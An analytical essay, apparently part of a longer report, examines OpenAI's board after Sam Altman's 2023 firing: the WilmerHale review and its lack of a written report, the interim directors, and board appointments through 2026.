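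They had few ways to insist. In the United States, the right to sue a charity's board belongs mainly to its current directors and the state attorney general. A former director normally cannot sue over how her successors run an inquiry. Even a signed contract might not have helped much. Directors are supposed to use their own judgement about the charity's interests, so a judge would probably have been reluctant to order them to elect certain people or investigate in a certain way.

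The old board could have written the review's mandate itself before leaving. A resolution could have set out the questions, such as whether Altman had misled directors, and guaranteed the investigators access to staff and documents. On the new board, Taylor and Summers could have repealed it by outvoting D'Angelo two to one, but they would have had to do so in front of him. Without a mandate, they could narrow the inquiry just through the instructions they gave a law firm.

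A deadline would have been easier to get, since Altman had good reason to want the matter finished. It would have made little difference to the review, which ended within four months. It could have mattered more for Taylor's departure and the appointment of directors with a background in safety, because delays there did not look like a broken promise to anyone.

A promise to publish the findings would have been worth the most, because Toner, McCauley and the staff could then have compared the conclusions with what they knew. Platformer noted at the time that there was "no guarantee" of publication, and saw a case for releasing at least part of the results.

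There were reasonable arguments against publishing the investigators' report. According to Toner, some employees feared retaliation, and they might have told investigators less if they expected their words to be published. Investors were considering lawsuits, and a published report would have helped their lawyers. A summary written by the investigators, with the witnesses' names removed, would have met most of these objections. But Altman could not know what the summary would contain, which made it a real risk for him and probably the hardest of the protections to obtain.

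Under the 2016 bylaws, either Toner or McCauley could also have made her resignation take effect only when the review ended. She and D'Angelo would then have held two of the four votes, enough to block the other two directors. That makes it hard to imagine Altman agreeing, and the staff had demanded that all the directors resign.

None of this would have guaranteed consequences. Platformer noted that it was unclear what an investigation would have to find to justify removing Altman, especially to employees who had almost unanimously supported him. After a damning report, the new directors would have faced the same choice that had defeated the old ones, but they could have explained their reasons.

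The departing directors could rely only on D'Angelo, the reputations of Taylor and Summers, and the public statements of 29 November to ensure that the promises were kept. These were enough to get them broadly kept. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was over and that three new directors were joining the board, along with Altman. By then Toner and McCauley could object to how the board had carried out the promises only as members of the public.

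## The independent review of the firing

The departing directors had to take some promises on trust, and the first to come due was the inquiry into the firing. The law firm WilmerHale spent three months on it, and on 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that he was staying. Two years later The New Yorker reported that the investigators had never written a report.

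### What each side wanted from an inquiry

When Emmett Shear became interim chief executive, he posted a plan for his first 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reproduced the post, dated 20 November. The first item was to bring in an outside investigator to examine "the entire process leading up to this point" and write "a full report". Shear said he would push for "significant governance changes" if the results called for them.

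The old board had just appointed Shear, but his planned inquiry into the "entire process" would have covered the directors' conduct as well as Altman's. He wrote that the process and communications around Altman's removal had been "handled very badly". Shear lost the job within days, so he never hired an investigator.

The departing directors demanded an independent inquiry into Altman's conduct, according to Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?*, a summary of the New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow called the inquiry a condition of their departure in The Verge's interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. The directors had failed to explain the firing themselves. They presumably hoped that an outside firm would review the evidence, question the executives who had complained in private, and reach conclusions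 that staff and investors would believe.

Altman hoped the review would clear him. He had first demanded that the board do so, but settled for returning before the review reached a verdict. Most of the staff had demanded his return without knowing what he had done, if anything, and investors wanted assurance that there was no hidden scandal. Everyone could accept an inquiry in November because they had not agreed on what it would cover.

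### A committee of two

The interim board chose Taylor and Summers to oversee the review. It was right to leave out D'Angelo, because he would have been judging his own decision. Without him, the committee had no one who had heard the old board's discussions, but the investigators could still interview him as a witness.

The case for Taylor and Summers was that neither had sat on the old board or worked for OpenAI. Companies in trouble often bring in new directors to lead investigations. When Enron was collapsing in 2001, the law school dean William Powers joined its board to lead the investigation into its finances.

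The objection to the two directors was that they owed their seats to a negotiation that Altman took part in. Farrow calls them the two directors "Sam helped install", which is accurate but incomplete, because the directors who fired Altman also helped install them.

A more serious difficulty was that Taylor and Summers were also responsible for holding OpenAI together. Deciding that Altman had to go could have restarted the crisis they had joined the board to end. Even if they were honest, they could have hoped for good news from the lawyers. A retired judge with no seat on the board would not have had this problem, though the board would still have had to decide what to do with the judge's conclusions.

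Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified in October 2025 that he knew of no reason to doubt the committee's independence. His testimony is some evidence of that independence, since he had written the memo against Altman, but he also said that he had been too removed from the inquiry to judge it.

### WilmerHale's instructions

On 8 December 2023 Taylor added an update to the messages he and Altman had published on 29 November. The committee had interviewed several leading law firms and chosen two WilmerHale partners, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin. Taylor said he had full confidence in their ability to carry out an "effective and timely review".

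WilmerHale was a respectable choice. Sahni was a former federal prosecutor, and Farrow pointed out that the firm had worked on the investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two of the biggest American accounting scandals. A firm like that has a reputation to protect, and its lawyers know how to question reluctant executives.

Taylor and Summers hired WilmerHale, could decide which questions it would look into, and controlled what became public afterwards. The firm's reputation made it unlikely that its lawyers would invent or suppress findings for them, but offered much less protection against a client who asked narrow questions.

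OpenAI did not describe the review's scope in any detail until the review was over. In its March statement, OpenAI said that the committee had retained WilmerHale to examine the events concerning the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. WilmerHale had also evaluated "management and governance issues" that people had raised with the old board, and others that it found itself.

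On paper, the review's scope is broad and would include, for example, everything in Sutskever's 52-page memo. The New Yorker collected complaints about what happened in practice. In thezvi's paraphrase, the inquiry, which he calls "mostly fake", concentrated on narrow claims about possible crimes and looked for a way to "acquit" Altman so that everyone could get back to work.

The amount of work WilmerHale did makes it hard to believe that the review was "mostly fake". Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with members of the old board, OpenAI executives, the old board's advisers and other witnesses whom OpenAI did not describe. These were the right people to ask, and the documents would have let the lawyers check their accounts, which the old board had mostly failed to do.

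But the complaint that the review was too narrow could still be right, because lawyers can read 30,000 documents to answer a small question. OpenAI's summary offers some support for the complaint. It ruled out concerns about OpenAI's finances and its statements to investors, customers and business partners. Outsiders might have sued the company over these matters, and a committee worried mainly about legal trouble would have wanted answers on them first.

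The witnesses also had reasons to be careful. Altman was running the company throughout the review, so the lawyers were asking employees about their boss, and Toner has said that some employees feared retaliation. OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline on the day the review ended, too late to help the investigators. WilmerHale could not compel anyone to talk, and OpenAI said that "many" employees had cooperated, without saying how many had declined.

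Boards sometimes put an executive on leave during an investigation for this reason. Taylor and Summers probably could not have done so in December 2023, a few weeks after nearly the whole staff had threatened to quit unless Altman came back.

### What WilmerHale found

OpenAI published the findings in a summary of its own. They were:

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the events of 17 November.
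- The old board's public statement that day accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The directors believed that firing Altman would ease internal management problems, and did not expect it to destabilise the company.
- They did not fire him over the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.
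- They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry, and without giving Altman an opportunity to respond.
- They acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

The criticism of the process is the most convincing part of the review, because evidence from the side that fired Altman supports it. The old board did not investigate Murati's stories further before acting. Sutskever, who had passed them on without checking them, testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

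When the old board fired Altman in November 2023, it said that he "was not consistently candid". WilmerHale concluded that this statement accurately described the directors' reasons, meaning that they believed it and were not hiding another motive. But OpenAI published no finding on whether they were right, and the summary of the review, released four months later, left open whether Altman had misled the board.

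OpenAI also published no finding on whether Brockman's removal from the board was justified, although it was within the scope of the review. The written summary mentions a loss of trust only in Altman, but on a call with reporters Taylor spoke of a "significant breakdown of trust between the prior board and Sam and Greg", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

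On the same call Taylor said the review had concluded that the old board "acted in good faith". This was generous to Toner, McCauley and the others, and the phrase does not appear in the written summary. He also said that it was "simply a breakdown in trust". "Simply" understates the problem, because a part-time board learns most of what it knows about a company from the chief executive and can do little supervising if it cannot believe him.

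The finding about safety also needs some care, because two reported incidents involved safety reviews. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon thought of the role of the deployment safety board, OpenAI's internal body for reviewing new models, in a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. The New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi, also reported that an employee told McCauley about a "breach" in India as she was leaving a meeting. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing the board.

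A director could believe that GPT-4 Turbo was perfectly safe and still object to false statements about who had checked it. So WilmerHale could be right that the directors did not fire Altman because they thought a product was dangerous, and safety could still have been part of the reason they cared about his honesty. (The evidence on GPT-4 Turbo is weak, though. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed sending the model through the safety board.)

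### "Did not mandate removal"

The finding that mattered most to Altman, that the old board did not have to dismiss him, set a low bar for him to clear. Boards dismiss chief executives for many reasons that do not oblige them to, such as poor results or a bad relationship with the directors. Very little conduct leaves a board with no choice, though stealing from the company probably would. WilmerHale also found that the old board was entitled to dismiss Altman, which puts his case among the majority of disputes about chief executives, where dismissal is allowed but not required.

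There is a reading more favourable to Altman. If lying to the board always requires dismissal, then WilmerHale cannot have found that he lied. But OpenAI did not explain what standard the lawyers had used, and plenty of boards have kept executives who misled them. A person close to the inquiry was less flattering. Mint quotes this person as having told The New Yorker that the review "did not conclude that Sam was a George Washington cherry tree of integrity". (In the legend, the young Washington cannot tell a lie about cutting down his father's cherry tree.)

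As far as OpenAI's statement shows, keeping Altman was a business judgement by the directors, not a decision by WilmerHale. Taylor and Summers recommended that the board endorse his rehiring, and the board expressed its "full confidence" in him and Brockman. OpenAI announced this together with WilmerHale's findings, Altman's return to the board and the election of three new directors, so readers could easily have thought that the lawyers had approved all of it.

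Headlines about the review varied. The Japan Times' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman returns to board after probe clears him* (2024) reported in its opening that the investigation had cleared Altman of any wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired", a more careful claim than its title. The headline of Gerut's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) instead mentioned the "loss of trust".

Taylor said, "we have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI". He was speaking as board chair, so "we" probably included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier. D'Angelo may have changed his mind after hearing the findings. He may also have thought Altman should stay because the events of November had shown what would happen if he left, or seen no point in losing a vote two to one. If D'Angelo did vote for the conclusion, his vote is some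 evidence that the review found nothing much worse than he already knew.

### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley responded to the announcement with a joint statement. They said they hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission, and that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable.

In their May 2024 article in The Economist, they mainly argued for government regulation of AI, but they also complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the review's conclusion and had not released the investigators' report to employees, the press or the public. They evidently assumed, like almost everyone else, that the investigators had written a report.

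They also disputed the standard the review used to judge the firing. They wrote that senior leaders at OpenAI had told the old board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". They left open whether such behaviour should force out a chief executive at an ordinary company, but they stood by the firing because OpenAI's board had a duty to oversee the company independently and protect its public-interest mission.

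This position is reasonable, and the review does not really contradict it. WilmerHale accepted that the directors had the discretion to dismiss Altman, and Toner and McCauley were explaining why a board with their particular duties would use that discretion.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They defended the review by citing its size and said they had carefully considered the ample input both women had given it. They wrote that the findings "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's replacement", and quoted the list of things that had not caused the firing. They added that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". They regretted that Toner kept revisiting matters the review had already examined.

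The list they quoted covered statements to investors, customers and business partners. It did not address the old directors' main charge, that Altman had misled the board. If WilmerHale had found that Altman was honest with his directors, this was the obvious time for Taylor and Summers to say so.

Their own experience of Altman is better evidence, since directors who deal with a chief executive nearly every day learn something about him. But Altman had a strong reason to be forthcoming with them, because he had just lost his job for a lack of candour and the two men were overseeing an investigation of him for much of that time.

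Taylor and Summers could also have published more, since the lawyers had reported to them. Toner and McCauley knew only what they had said to the lawyers.

### No written report

In April 2026 Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that there was nothing more to publish because WilmerHale had delivered its findings in oral briefings. Farrow told The Verge that he and Marantz had confirmed this, and that the public got only an 800-word press release. About half of the release deals with the review. The rest covers the new directors, changes to governance and expressions of confidence.

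OpenAI did not mention a report when it described the review in March 2024. It referred to "findings" and said that WilmerHale had "briefed the Special Committee several times" on its progress and conclusions. Journalists assumed that a report existed, and OODA Loop said the lawyers had submitted one that OpenAI had chosen not to publish.

Farrow compared the case with WilmerHale's work on Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports hundreds of pages long. The comparison is a little unfair because Enron and WorldCom were public companies whose false accounts had cost investors billions of dollars, and the authorities were demanding explanations. OpenAI was privately held, and nobody had shown that it had cheated its investors. Private companies often settle disputes over an executive without telling the public anything.

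Lawyers also commonly give oral briefings because opponents cannot demand a report in court if it was never written. Musk had filed the first version of his lawsuit on 29 February 2024, eight days before OpenAI announced the review's results, but OpenAI has not said that this was the reason for an oral briefing.

It would better explain why OpenAI did not publish a report than why nobody wrote one. Law firms regularly give boards confidential written advice, and Taylor and Summers could have kept a private report for their successors. Without one, knowledge of the conclusions depended on the memories and notes of the people who attended the briefings. Any later director who wanted to know whether a new complaint about Altman resembled an old one would have had to ask them.

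According to the New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes, many current and former employees were "shocked" by the lack of disclosure. Shear had promised a "full report", but Taylor had promised only "a review", which did take place.

Farrow also thinks the missing report could cause OpenAI legal trouble. Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper reason inspect certain company records. If OpenAI sold shares to the public, he suggested, shareholders might use this right to demand the documents behind the review. It is unclear how much they would get. He would like the law to require written records of internal investigations like this one.

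### Who heard the findings

The New Yorker also reported conflicting accounts of which directors had received the briefings. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had heard them. Altman said he believed that all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had. A person with direct knowledge of the situation told the magazine that this was "an absolute, outright lie."

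Farrow concluded that Altman's answer does appear to be untrue, but allowed that he might have been misinformed. This seems right. Altman was the subject of the review and wasn't responsible for arranging briefings about himself, so he could easily have assumed they took place. The person who called the answer a lie is anonymous, and to be sure of that they would have to know what Altman knew as well as who was in the room.

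OpenAI's 2024 statement fits the critics' version better than Altman's. It mentions briefings only for the committee. It also says the committee expressed confidence in Altman "with knowledge of the review's findings", but does not use those words about the full board. This is not proof, since a press release need not list every meeting, but if OpenAI had briefed the full board, it would have had good reason to say so.

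The briefing matters because the directors who joined later would have to supervise Altman. If nobody briefed them, they knew little about his record beyond what was in the press release. Some board members told The New Yorker that doubts about the integrity of the review could lead to "a need for another investigation", and Farrow said that some thought the briefing should have happened.

Altman gave Farrow a fuller answer to the underlying accusations than the review's summary contained. He attributed the trait people complained of to a wish to please and a dislike of conflict. He accepted that it had caused him problems, particularly earlier in his career, and said he had at least partly moved past it. OpenAI has said that the committee gave WilmerHale the "resources and authority necessary to conduct a comprehensive review".

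Some of Altman's backers have become less sure of him. Farrow described a prominent investor who had given Altman the benefit of the doubt in 2023 but now thought nobody had taken him "out behind the woodshed" to the extent necessary. Other investors told Farrow they would have been more worried in 2023 if they had known what the accusations were. They would have learned this from a proper report in March 2024, whatever it concluded.

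The New Yorker's evidence also has limits. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz said they had spoken to more than a hundred people and found many smaller incidents but no single conclusive piece of evidence. The incidents ranged from a claim to be a champion table tennis player, which Altman says was probably a joke, to allegations that he misled directors and executives about safety testing.

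A review that asks whether anything Altman did required his dismissal could consider each of these incidents and correctly answer no every time. But the old board based its argument on the incidents taken together. Still, a long list of small incidents can make almost anyone look bad, especially if the people who compiled it already distrusted that person. WilmerHale had the documents and access to check each incident, and it would be very useful to know how many the evidence supported.

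### How far to trust the result

Outsiders can rarely check an internal investigation directly, but they can look at how the company set it up and what it disclosed. The table applies five tests of this kind to OpenAI's review.

| Test | What would be reassuring | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the investigators | People who could live with either result | Two new directors acceptable to both sides, who also had to keep the company together |
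| Scope | Specific questions, made public at the start | A general description, made public at the end |
| Access to witnesses | Everyone relevant, with protection for those who feared the chief executive | Old directors, executives and many employees, while Altman ran the company |
| Written findings | A reasoned report that later directors could read | Oral briefings |
| Publication | The report, or a summary by the investigators | A summary released by the committee |

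The best feature of the review was that the investigators spoke to the people who had fired Altman. Toner and McCauley have not complained that anyone stopped them from giving their side. The choice of Taylor and Summers was defensible, given how few people both sides would have accepted. The lack of a written report is much harder to defend, and it makes the other weaknesses worse. With a report, a later director could have seen what the lawyers asked and whether the committee's summary was fair.

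Some of the published findings are more credible than others. WilmerHale found that the old board acted hastily and without a full inquiry. The old board had every reason to object if this was wrong, and one of its members has since said much the same under oath. The lawyers also probably did not find embezzlement or anything equally serious, since it would likely have leaked by now. But on whether Altman was honest with his directors, the depositions in *Musk v. Altman* are better evidence than the review, because the public can read the witnesses' testimony, including their answers to a hostile lawyer.

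## Enlarging the board and the end of the interim

The interim board's two main jobs were overseeing a review of the firing, which took three months, and choosing more directors. Its choice of directors has affected OpenAI for much longer, because each director it elected could vote on later ones.

Under the nonprofit's bylaws, the sitting directors elected new ones by majority vote, and no shareholders could overrule them. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the time of the crisis, described the board as "answerable only to itself". Any two of the three interim directors could elect whomever they liked, even if D'Angelo objected to Altman's friends or Taylor objected to his critics.

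Later directors could reverse most of the interim board's decisions, including the one to keep Altman, but they were unlikely to undo their own election. The first appointments, in March 2024, brought the board to seven members. Assuming the voting rule stayed the same, those seven had a majority each time the board added a director over the next two years. In July 2026, the five who remained were still a majority of the eight-member board.

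### From three directors to seven

On 8 March 2024, the day it announced the end of the review, OpenAI (2024) added four people to the board. Three of them were new:

- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician who had led drug development at Genentech and later ran the Gates Foundation
- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former general counsel of Sony
- Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, who had earlier run the Facebook app

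Altman was the fourth director added. Brockman, who had chaired the board until the firing, did not get his seat back. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo stayed, so the board grew from three members to seven.

Little is known about how the three men ran the search. OpenAI's announcements do not mention a search firm, a list of candidates or a nomination procedure. In December 2023 Taylor told the staff only that the board would keep recruiting during the review. Altman had already said he looked forward to working with the directors on the search. He had no vote, but he could have suggested candidates or objected to some.

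The new directors' careers hint at how they were chosen but don't show who proposed whom. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann to Altman in the November messages. She had also been a director of Meta, which owns Facebook, and Simo had spent about a decade there. Taylor and D'Angelo had both been Facebook's chief technology officer. Seligman, a lawyer, had represented Bill Clinton, in whose cabinet Summers served. Perhaps the three interim directors started with people they knew or could easily ask about, which would have been sensible since they had other jobs. But senior people in American business often have connections like these.

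The appointments answered some criticism of the interim board. VentureBeat had pointed out the irony of three white men deciding the board's future diversity. All three newcomers were women, and Fortune (2024) suggested that the choice could be a response to such complaints. Seligman also brought the legal knowledge that one critic had asked for.

### The reported target of nine

OpenAI called the March appointments a "first step" but did not say how many more would follow. The usual figure for the enlarged board, "up to nine people", comes from The Verge's *Sam Altman to return as CEO of OpenAI* (2023), which cited people familiar with the negotiations.

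Nine was a plausible target, since it would have restored the board to its size at the beginning of 2023. The board reached nine in August 2024 and passed it five months later:

| Date | Change | Directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo take over | 3 |
| March 2024 | Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo join; Altman returns | 7 |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | 8 |
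| August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | 9 |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins | 10 |
| By October 2025 | Simo has left | 9 |
| November 2025 | Summers resigns | 8 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince join | 10 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | 11 |

The anonymous sources were therefore roughly right about the size of the board. If anyone had agreed to a firm limit of nine, the directors exceeded it.

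In December 2026 the eleven directors were Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Nakasone, Kolter, Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince and Christiano. Only Taylor and D'Angelo remained from the interim board.

Simo became OpenAI's head of applications, the company's second-ranking job according to Stanciuc's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* (2026), and Neowin's October 2025 list of directors no longer includes her. One of the three outsiders whom the interim board had chosen to supervise Altman thus ended up working for him. There is no sign that anyone planned this in 2024, but her departure from the board left it with one fewer independent director. She moved to a part-time advisory role in July 2026 because of illness.

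### Altman's return

Altman had accepted losing his board seat in November 2023 to get his job back. He was off the board for 100 days, counting from the formal handover on 29 November. His return to the board was no surprise, because he had wanted a seat on the larger board from the start. Microsoft had also wanted a seat but never got a vote.

By the time Altman rejoined the board, his agreement to stay off it had served much of its purpose, because he had stayed off until the review was finished and the interim board had chosen three new members. No public version of the deal includes a minimum time away, so his return did not break any known commitment.

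Six of the eleven directors serving in December 2026 joined after Altman returned to the board, when he could again vote on appointments. The concession would have mattered considerably more if the settlement had kept him off the board until it reached its full size.

Altman's vote also counted for less than it had on the board that fired him. OpenAI employees had held three of that board's six seats, including his and Brockman's, but in March 2024 he was the only employee among seven directors. However, dismissing him became harder than it had been under the interim board, when two votes were enough. It now took four, which in practice meant four of the other six directors.

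OpenAI did not say who voted on Altman's return to the board. If the interim directors made all the appointments at once, two of the three could have decided it. They could instead have elected the three newcomers first and let a board of six decide whether he should have a seat. That would have looked better, but it might not have made much difference if, as The New Yorker's source said, nobody briefed the newcomers on the review.

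### Technology, safety and policy

Taylor had promised a board whose experience ranged "from technology to safety to policy". In March 2024 OpenAI described the new directors' backgrounds as "technology, nonprofit and board governance". Simo clearly knew technology. Desmond-Hellmann sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and both she and Seligman had dealt with regulators, so they had some experience relevant to policy. OpenAI did not claim that any of them was an expert on AI safety.

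The best argument that the March appointments covered safety is Desmond-Hellmann's experience developing cancer drugs. A drug company has to show regulators that a product is safe enough before selling it, and this experience is useful for a board that may have to decide whether to release an AI system. But she would still have depended on others to tell her what could go wrong with one.

In May 2024 the board set up a committee to make recommendations on safety and security. Its first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). None of them was a safety specialist, and Altman would help examine decisions made by the company he ran. Nakasone, a retired general, joined the committee in June.

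The first specialist was Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University whose research includes how users can trick AI models into ignoring their safeguards. He joined the board in August 2024, more than eight months after Toner resigned. OpenAI had released a major new model, GPT-4o, in the meantime. In September, Kolter became chair of the safety committee and Altman left it.

People who worry mainly about humans losing control of very capable AI might say the interim ended later. Christiano, who joined the board in September 2026, is one of the best-known researchers on that problem. He led work on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and the old board had considered him for a seat before it fired Altman. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, praised him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate".

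Neither Kolter nor Christiano has a vote on the separate board of OpenAI's for-profit company, where both are observers. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the foundation appoints that board and can replace its members, and the foundation's safety committee covers the whole company. Directors who sit only on the foundation's board also don't have to worry about losing a seat on the company's board.

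Taylor eventually kept his promise, but the board added safety expertise late, and most of the directors still have a business background. The Nightly's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board* described the shift from academics and researchers to business people in November 2023. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the July 2026 appointments of Vélez and Vince to a possible stock market listing in 2027.

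### When did the interim end?

The most natural end date for the interim is 8 March 2024. The review was over, and the board had grown from three members to seven. But all three interim members kept their seats, and Taylor remained chair. Kowatek's *OpenAI announces new board members, reinstates CEO Sam Altman* called the interim board "transitory" and noted in the same sentence that its members would not be stepping down.

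It is not clear that all three initial directors were ever expected to leave. OpenAI's phrase "initial board" implies that more directors would join, but not that the first ones would leave. The Verge's sources spoke of an "expanded" board, which suggests that they would stay. The Verge also reported that D'Angelo had kept his seat to give the old board some representation, and that reason applied as much to a board of seven as to a board of three. Taylor, however, had said publicly that he intended to step away once the transitional work was done.

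Summers was the only one of the three to leave, and he did so over his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, not because the transition was complete. In November 2025 US lawmakers released his correspondence with Epstein, who had died in 2019. Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" of having continued to communicate with Epstein and would step away from public commitments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025). He resigned from OpenAI's board two days after that statement, on 19 November, almost exactly two years after the deal that had put him there. Hutchinson (2025) reported in *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations* that the other directors said they respected his decision and thanked him for his contributions.

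Critics can fairly say that a caretaker board made itself permanent. Toner and McCauley handed their votes to people whose reported job was to find a proper board, and those people then kept seats on it. Nobody outside the board could remove them. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo were all still directors in October 2025, when they took part in a much larger decision than any the settlement had mentioned. OpenAI restructured again, giving the nonprofit continued control and a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion. OpenAI's *Our structure* records that the board approved the terms unanimously.

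But the interim directors did not act as if they wanted to hold on to power. They began with all the votes and elected so many other people that Taylor and D'Angelo now have two out of eleven. There were also good reasons not to replace everyone in March 2024. Musk had just sued, and the staff had been through three changes of chief executive in less than two weeks the previous November. Three of the other four directors were new and the fourth was Altman, so if the whole interim board had left, he would have been the only director with any experience of running or overseeing OpenAI.

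This argument is weaker for the period after October 2025. Changing the chair during the restructuring talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which lasted almost a year, would have been awkward. But once the restructuring was complete, the board had nine members, the review was long finished and OpenAI had changed its governance about as thoroughly as it could. Taylor seems to have had no transitional tasks left, yet he became chair of both the foundation and the company. The trial in the spring of 2026 and the possible listing were reasons for him to stay a little longer, but OpenAI will probably always have similar reasons to delay a change of chair.

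Three years is not long for a chair, and the other directors may well want Taylor to continue. A less comfortable reason to keep him is that he may be the only remaining director who knows first-hand what WilmerHale's lawyers concluded about Altman. According to The New Yorker's source, only Taylor and Summers heard the firm's briefings, and Summers has since resigned. Taylor would be easier to replace if the lawyers had written a report.
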